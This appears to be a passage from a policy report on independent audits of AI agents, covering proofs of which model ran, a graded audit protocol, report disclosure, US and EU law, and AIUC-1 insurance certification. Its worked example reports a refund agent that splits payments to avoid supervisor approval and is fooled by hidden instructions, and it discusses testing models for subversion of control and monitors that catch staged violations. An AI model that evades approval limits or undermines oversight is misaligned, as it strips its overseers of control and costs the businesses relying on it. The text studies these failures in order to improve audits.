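A dishonest provider could also recognise the lab's account and always give it the right model. The lab should therefore send its questions through the airline's ordinary account, mixed in with real claims.

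### Proving which model ran

Cryptography could provide much stronger evidence. The provider publishes a commitment, which binds it to specific model weights and settings without revealing them. It can then attach a mathematical proof to any response, showing that the committed model produced it. The lab would name the commitment in its report, and the airline could check that later responses came from the same model.

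Such proofs used to be too slow to use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) now puts published systems at roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, proving a refund that took the agent 5,000 tokens would take between 100 seconds and 75 minutes, and probably longer for the largest models. That is too slow to prove every claim but fast enough for a random sample of 100 a month. If all 100 proofs passed, the rule of three would put the share of claims handled by the wrong model below about 3 per cent.

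The fastest systems offer weaker guarantees. *Sable* (2026) is near the bottom of that range for a model with 32 billion parameters, but it does not keep the weights secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system, but it replaces cryptographic certainty with an assumption about how models' internal values differ.

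Song's system hides the weights and works with the model as the provider runs it, whereas earlier systems proved a simplified version. It took 450 seconds of processing to produce one proof for a tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters. To save time, it checks only a sample of the computation, and by default it tolerates cheating on just under half of the whole computation. Lowering that tolerance to 10 per cent makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even a perfect proof would not show that the agent's tools returned accurate information or that the model behaved well.

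For now, the refund lab should compare outputs regularly, which would also help show whether the supplier is announcing model updates as promised. Proofs will be more useful once a large provider offers them for its main models.

### A graded protocol

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* sets out a protocol, published in September 2026, that gives an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3. The principal grade (P) reflects who controls the assessor. The substrate grade (S) reflects how far the assessor's AI tools share models, software and hosting with the agent under test. The evidence grade (E) reflects who could have altered the records.

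| Grade | P: who controls the assessor | S: what the assessor's tools share with the agent | E: what the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the assessed company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness |
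| 3 | An assessor that a third party appoints and pays | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested hardware or proofs of which model ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, min(P, S, E), because a single weakness can produce an undeserved pass. Even a regulator's in-house assessor would get 0 if it relied on the agent's own account of its work.

The protocol measures shared error with the two formulas above, for joint misses and for the effective number of judges. A third formula shows why adding judges may not help. Suppose a share γ of failures defeats every judge built on the same components, and each judge independently misses a share q of the rest. The chance that a failure escapes k judges is then γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the chance can't fall below γ. The paper's calculation, which uses Kohli's result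 and assumes that each judge misses 10 per cent of failures, gives an upper limit of 4.6 per cent for γ. The true value could also be zero, because correlations between pairs of judges don't determine it.

An assessment has seven steps:

1. List every agent involved, including the assessor's own, with its tools and permissions.
2. Record who pays, hosts and can instruct each party.
3. Compare the models, tools and safeguards on both sides. If either side withholds this information, S cannot exceed 1.
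4. Collect the evidence and grade each record. The weakest record that the conclusion depends on sets E.
5. Test the agent's behaviour using tools that differ from its own.
6. Have a named person, with authority to refuse, decide the opinion.
7. Publish the opinion with all three grades, the share of important records that state their coverage and, if known, how often the assessor misses faults or raises false alarms.

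Suppose the supplier pays an outside lab to test the refund agent. The lab uses the agent's own model as its judge, runs it on the supplier's machines, and reads the supplier's ordinary logs. The lab gets 2 for control, 0 for judging and 1 for logs, so the overall grade is 0. If the lab instead checks payments with its own script and has an outside party witness the signed logs, the grades for that test rise to 3 for judging and 2 for logs, while control stays at 2. A 3 for control would require someone other than the supplier to choose and pay the lab, as a pooled fund would.

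### Whether a grade is better than a yes or no

An outside lab ran both versions of that refund test, so a simple declaration of independence would be the same for each. The airline can see from the grades what was wrong with the first version and what the lab could do about it.

Public documents rarely give enough detail to assign such grades. In their review of 63 public documents, Shi and DiFranzo also looked for validator independence, meaning that whatever checked an agent's work was separate from the agent or used meaningfully different evidence. Only four documents clearly showed it, 36 partly showed it, 20 were unclear, two showed that it was missing, and it did not apply to one. By contrast, 37 clearly described logs or other monitoring. One researcher did most of the coding, the sample was not random, and developers may have checks they don't publish. The review also covered checks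 on agents' work in general, not outside labs in particular. Still, if labs had to publish their grades, suppliers would have to disclose more than most of these documents contain.

The overall grade is less useful than the three grades behind it. The paper models an audit of an agent that checks invoices, and calculates how often each kind of audit would find and report the type of fault it handles worst. An in-house team with different tools and attested records, graded 1, 3 and 3, would report 51.6 per cent of such faults. An outside firm graded 2 on everything would report 45.8 per cent, despite its higher overall grade. These figures rest on assumed values, so they illustrate how the scale can mislead but don't measure how well real audits perform.

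The substrate grade also ignores accuracy, which Gorbett and colleagues found more important than a model's family. Suppose the lab's first judge misses 10 per cent of failures. A second judge from the same family also misses 10 per cent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, so 5.5 per cent of failures get past both. A judge from another vendor misses 35 per cent, but its correlation with the first is only 0.2. That pair misses 6.4 per cent, yet the protocol would favour it. The protocol's final step includes a request for the assessor's error rates, which partly corrects for this, but only if someone has measured them.

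The scale for control is also crude. A lab that earns 1 per cent of its income from the supplier gets the same score of 2 as one that earns 80 per cent. METR, which takes no fee but needs the developer's invitation, does not fit any of the four levels well. The scale does not cover friendships, job offers or free credits.

Nobody has yet tested whether higher grades mean fewer missed faults, and the one outside organisation known to have used the protocol graded itself. Regulators and buyers should therefore ask labs to publish the three grades with the facts that support them, but should not yet require any particular grade for approval.

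## How results enter decisions, law and insurance

In its final test of the refund agent, the lab sends 300 different claims above $300, and the agent splits the payment on 12 of them to avoid asking a supervisor. The airline will use the lab's report to decide whether to buy the agent, the supplier to decide whether to fix it, and an insurer to set a premium. A court may one day use the same report to decide who was careless.

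### What the report should contain

Kalkar and colleagues want a final report to connect each conclusion to its evidence, explain uncertainty and conflicting results, and list the conditions nobody tested. For the refund agent, the first page might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | On claims above $300, the agent pays more than $300 without approval less than 1 per cent of the time |
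| Boundary | This version of the model, scaffold, instructions and payment tool; English-language emails; the airline's own tickets |
| Method | 300 different claims, one run each, in a copy of the booking system; a script compared payments with approvals |
| Result | 12 failures (4 per cent); the true rate is above 2.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence; requirement not met |
| Not tested | Other languages; emails from customers' own AI agents; behaviour when the agent does not suspect a test |
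| Expiry | Six months after issue, or at any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund limit, whichever comes first |
| Supplier's reply | Disputes 3 of the 12 failures, because a supervisor had approved them by email |

Printing the supplier's reply lets readers check whether it changes the result. If the supplier is right about all three cases, the agent failed nine times and the lower bound drops to about 1.6 per cent, but the agent still misses the requirement.

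Kalkar and colleagues would give the company a defined opportunity to respond, by fixing the fault or disputing it with reasons. For each serious fault, the lab would state what evidence would show that the supplier had dealt with it. If the supplier made the agent add up earlier payments on a claim, the lab would repeat the test and look for side effects, such as the agent refusing a passenger who has valid claims for two separate flights. Technical disputes would go to a panel of other designated assessors, and anything left unresolved would stay visible in the record.

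Kalkar and colleagues propose making "insufficient evidence" a valid outcome, so that a company could not escape a bad finding by withholding records. This works only if readers understand that the outcome leaves the question unanswered. If an airline reads it as "no problems found", it rewards the supplier for withholding records.

An assessor can disclose such gaps only if its contract allows it. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls meta-transparency. With that right, an assessor can fill in the "not tested" row even when the developer removes findings from other rows.

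### Who gets which part

The full report on the refund agent would include the hidden instructions that fooled it, which nobody should publish while the agent is in service. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose five levels of release. The company being assessed and the body that designates labs would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. People settling a dispute would see only the parts relevant to that dispute.

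At the third level, the supplier and the airline would each get the findings about their own system, but not the other's secrets. The airline would learn how often the agent splits payments under its fare rules, but not how the developer trained the model. Certifiers, standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymous figures pooled from many assessments, such as the share of refund agents that exceed their limits. The public would get a short formal statement of the boundary, the overall result and its limitations.

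This protects secrets well, but the public level gives little detail. A second airline considering the same agent, having taken no part in the assessment, might see only the public statement unless the supplier shared more. Charnock and colleagues want considerably more for embedded assessments of frontier developers, including detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings.

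### A verdict or the evidence

People who assess frontier models also disagree about whether they should be issuing verdicts yet. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's own safety claims, which the assessor would publicly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control:

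1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines the same four areas. A claim like the third is useful because a single transcript could disprove it, and an assessor could test the fourth by staging violations. The second is much harder to disprove, since a developer can always argue about what strong tests "suggest". Developers could also choose claims they know they can meet.

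Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to prove or disprove, and no company publishes a set of claims that covers all the important questions. Cotra thinks the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it, and that outside investigators should work like scientists, finding creative ways to test hypotheses and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

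Cotra expects three benefits from this. Developers could learn from one another in enough detail to try a safety practice on their own systems. Legal and social obstacles between competitors make that hard to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one.

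Cotra's argument is strongest for loss of control, because nobody yet knows which claims would be enough to show that a model is safe. A "verified" stamp on a vague claim would only reassure people. But Cotra accepts that trade secrets will limit how much evidence can be published, and notes that even METR's report on the Hugging Face incident left out the investigators' prompts and code.

Apollo's approach is strongest when someone has to make a decision and the claim is precise. An airline that can tolerate a 1 per cent failure rate needs to know whether the agent meets that limit, and if it were given 300 transcripts, it would still have to work that out itself. The same applies to a frontier developer that commits to a number, such as the share of violations its monitor catches.

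Cotra and Apollo differ more about what should come first than about their final goals. Cotra considers verification a valuable role for outsiders, and Apollo wants public reports and calls its principles a minimal starting point. For the refund agent, the lab can easily provide both a verdict and most of the evidence. It could publish the grading script and the anonymised results for each refund claim, withholding some claims for the retest. For loss of control, it should usually publish the evidence without an overall verdict until developers make more specific claims.

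### Decisions by developers and buyers

A finding can affect a model most directly through the developer's own decision about release. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The company made that decision itself, and no private assessor could have forced it to. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give their findings little weight in such decisions.

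A developer could give a lab's results more weight by deciding beforehand which findings would delay a release. It might promise to delay the release if its monitor caught fewer than 90 per cent of an assessor's staged violations, and to publish its reasons if it released anyway. Without such a promise, staff have to argue about what a bad result means when the launch date is already close.

Buyers have more leverage than assessors because they can refuse to pay. Without any new law, the airline could write the lab's test into its contract with the supplier. Payments would begin only when the agent met the 1 per cent requirement, the supplier would have to announce every model change, and the airline could suspend the service if the agent failed a retest. A small airline buying from a very large supplier may not get these terms, and would then have to accept the standard contract or choose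 another product.

### Laws that require or reward an assessment

Most of the American measures oblige or encourage companies to undergo an assessment without obliging them to act on what it finds. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it does | What a bad result compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Requires yearly audits of large frontier developers | Publication, with fines if the state sues over a violation |
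| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | Offers a seal and help in court to companies that volunteer | Nothing, but the product earns no seal |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 | Would require assessments every six months | Nothing unless it passes |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would provide for audits twice a year and shield assessors from lawsuits | Nothing unless it passes |
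| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Commits companies to internal controls and an outside auditor | Nothing in law |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers in force since 2 August 2026 | Lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models | Changes, restrictions or withdrawal, if the Commission orders them |

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

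The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, gives auditors a right to all the materials they reasonably need, a right that no voluntary evaluator has. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law, the audit's method and the auditors' conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. But the text does not stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad audit.

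The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest developer the law covers has revenue of just over $500 million, so the higher fine would be about 0.6 per cent of its annual revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Under the engrossed text, a developer can also be liable for failing to follow its own published safety framework. This is potentially the law's most useful provision, because a company that promises to delay a dangerous model would have to do so, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

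Shortly before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman described it as a transparency requirement that leaves judgement to the public and others. That is a little harsh, given the fines, but the central point is right. An auditor could find that a developer had followed every procedure in its framework even though the model might still be dangerous.

Neither federal proposal is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER AI Act, which covers only very large frontier developers and catastrophic risks, will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws on AI governance, so it could remove existing duties as well as create new ones. The engrossed Illinois text would let developers comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois requirements if the state found the federal law's audits and incident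 reporting at least as strict.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the accord, formally named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports.

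If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the report would go to the company's own directors, who could legally ignore it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The accord's text acknowledges that turning its steps into law over time may make sense.

Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that relying on self-policing was wise after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord may still be useful if it gets boards used to reading outside audits, but it gives directors no new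 powers.

### Europe's power to act on a finding

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body discussed here. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A validation lab could therefore test a model on the Commission's behalf, backed by legal powers that a contract with the developer would not provide.

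If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the provider to reduce it. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than a fine in Illinois.

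These powers are discretionary, so a bad finding compels a change only if officials decide to act on it. A report that the airline commissioned would not oblige them to act. The powers also apply to general-purpose models and would seldom help with a fault in one airline's refund instructions.

Under market-access rules, a failed assessment can automatically bar a company from selling its product. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), Vietnam requires high-risk AI systems to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. The EU AI Act also requires conformity assessments for certain high-risk systems, but lets many providers carry out their own. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk in the EU, where the categories cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

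### How a report reaches a court

In Connecticut, a good result can help a company defend itself in court. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) includes a pilot scheme for IVOs. The state sets safety goals, and the IVOs develop technical criteria and assess products that their makers submit voluntarily. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such schemes, says companies that pass will receive a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. The pilot runs for four years, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will recommend whether to make it permanent.

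Under an earlier bill, SB 5, a company could use its verification as evidence in private suits over personal injury or property damage, but not when the state took action against it, according to the AI audit company BABL AI. A Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2026) calls the provisions that replaced those in SB 5 "substantially similar".

Suppose the refund agent sends a passenger's itinerary to a stalker, who injures her, and she sues the supplier. The supplier could present its verification as evidence that it had taken care. The court would weigh this with the other evidence, so verification would help the supplier much less than the legal presumption that California's legislators considered and dropped. The passenger's lawyer could answer that the IVO tested payments and never asked the agent for an itinerary. How much the seal helped the supplier might then depend on the scope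 stated in the lab's report. In a suit over a missing $150 refund, the provision might not apply, because lost money may not count as injury or property damage.

Reports can also hurt the companies that commission them. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports in Illinois may guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Cooley sells such advice, but the concern is realistic. A supplier that expected to do badly could have its lawyers commission the first test, keep a bad result private and publish only a later pass. Courts could discourage this by requiring any company that relies on a favourable report to disclose every other outside test of the same product.

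### AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance

Insurance premiums can reflect small differences between agents, whereas a legal rule usually needs a pass mark. An insurer could charge the airline less if its agent split 1 per cent of payments instead of 4 per cent, and less again if the payment service blocked the split payments. To set these prices, the insurer needs test results it can trust. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 that links tests of agents to insurance.

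According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The standard has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The company seeking a certificate chooses an outside auditor, accredited by AIUC, to collect the evidence and write the report. The audits are annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter in between.

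The tests look fairly demanding. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. AIUC developed the standard with the nonprofit MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, and updates it every quarter. Sensiba sells these audits, so its claim that AIUC-1 is the most technically grounded certificate available is advertising. Still, quarterly tests of a working agent are better evidence about that agent than a certificate for a management system.

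Security commentator Zack Korman argues that AIUC's many roles create a conflict of interest at every step. A strict standard might put off customers, a harsh test would mean one fewer certificate issued, and each refused certificate could mean one fewer policy sold. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings paid for by the companies being rated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses caused by certified agents would hurt AIUC directly.

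This is a better answer than a rating agency could give, but its strength depends on how AIUC's income from an agent compares with the losses it expects to cover. Suppose a certified agent brings AIUC $30,000 a year in fees and premiums, and a weak agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing an insured loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so AIUC would still gain by certifying the weak agent. If the chance were 5 per cent, the expected loss would be $50,000 and AIUC would do better to refuse. AIUC also has less incentive to refuse weak agents if it passes most of the losses on to other insurers while keeping the fees.

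Insurance also leaves out harm that never becomes a claim. If the refund agent rejects valid requests, passengers lose money, but the airline saves money and has nothing to claim for. AIUC could therefore lose nothing on an agent that treated thousands of people unfairly. American fire insurers faced a similar question when they backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, but that laboratory tested products and did not sell policies. AIUC could move towards that separation by letting an outside accreditor approve its auditors and a separate lab repeat some of its tests.

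The AIUC-1 standard does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to check that scope and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also look closely at the tests behind the safety and society controls, because a company can satisfy some of those controls with documents alone.

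### When a pass does harm

UK AISI wrote in its account of the role of third-party evaluators that the science was too new for evaluations to certify a system as safe. This is still true for broad safety claims about frontier models. A narrow certificate, such as one for an agent that handles refunds, is easier to defend, but it can still leave people worse off if the test is weak and buyers take less care because they trust it.

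Suppose 20 per cent of refund agents on the market have a serious fault, and a weak test passes half of the faulty agents and 95 per cent of the sound ones. About 12 per cent of the agents that pass will still be faulty (0.10 ÷ 0.86). If airlines keep supervisors who catch 60 per cent of the wrong payments, passengers benefit from the test. But if airlines remove the supervisors because the agents passed, the certified agents will do more damage than untested ones did under supervision. Under supervision, 100 untested agents do as much harm as 8 unsupervised faulty ones (20 × 0.4), while 100 certified agents without supervisors include about 12 faulty ones.

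Legal protection adds to this problem by giving suppliers another reason to seek out a lenient test. Connecticut could reduce that risk by requiring each of its IVOs to publish how many planted faults its test catches. If a test caught only half of them, the supplier could still cite its pass in court, but the injured passenger's lawyer could point out that the test missed the rest.

An expiry date on a certificate helps, but even with AIUC's quarterly tests, a faulty model update could go undetected for almost three months. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want verification to continue after deployment and to draw on evidence from incidents and real use. A public register should also show whether a certificate is current, suspended or expired.

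Serious incidents should also trigger a review. Illinois will require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the engrossed text does not require a new audit afterwards. For the refund agent, one confirmed split payment in service could suspend the part of the certificate that covers payment limits until the lab has investigated. Suspending the whole certificate for every small error would give the supplier and the airline a strong reason not to report errors.

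The hardest safeguard to design is liability for the lab. The Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a lab that earns $80,000 from a test cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster, and the threat of such a claim could drive small labs out of the field. But the draft goes too far, because it would also protect a lab that carelessly forgot to read the logs. If the supplier could also use that lab's verification in its own defence, an injured passenger would be unable to sue the lab and would find it harder to win a case against the supplier.

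A better rule would make labs liable for negligence up to a limit, such as ten times the fee, and require them to carry insurance for it. On an $80,000 test, the limit would be $800,000. A lab would pay if it ignored its own plan or overlooked clear evidence in the logs, but not if it missed a fault that a competent lab would also have missed. Insurers would then have a reason to check how labs work, and would probably charge careless ones more.
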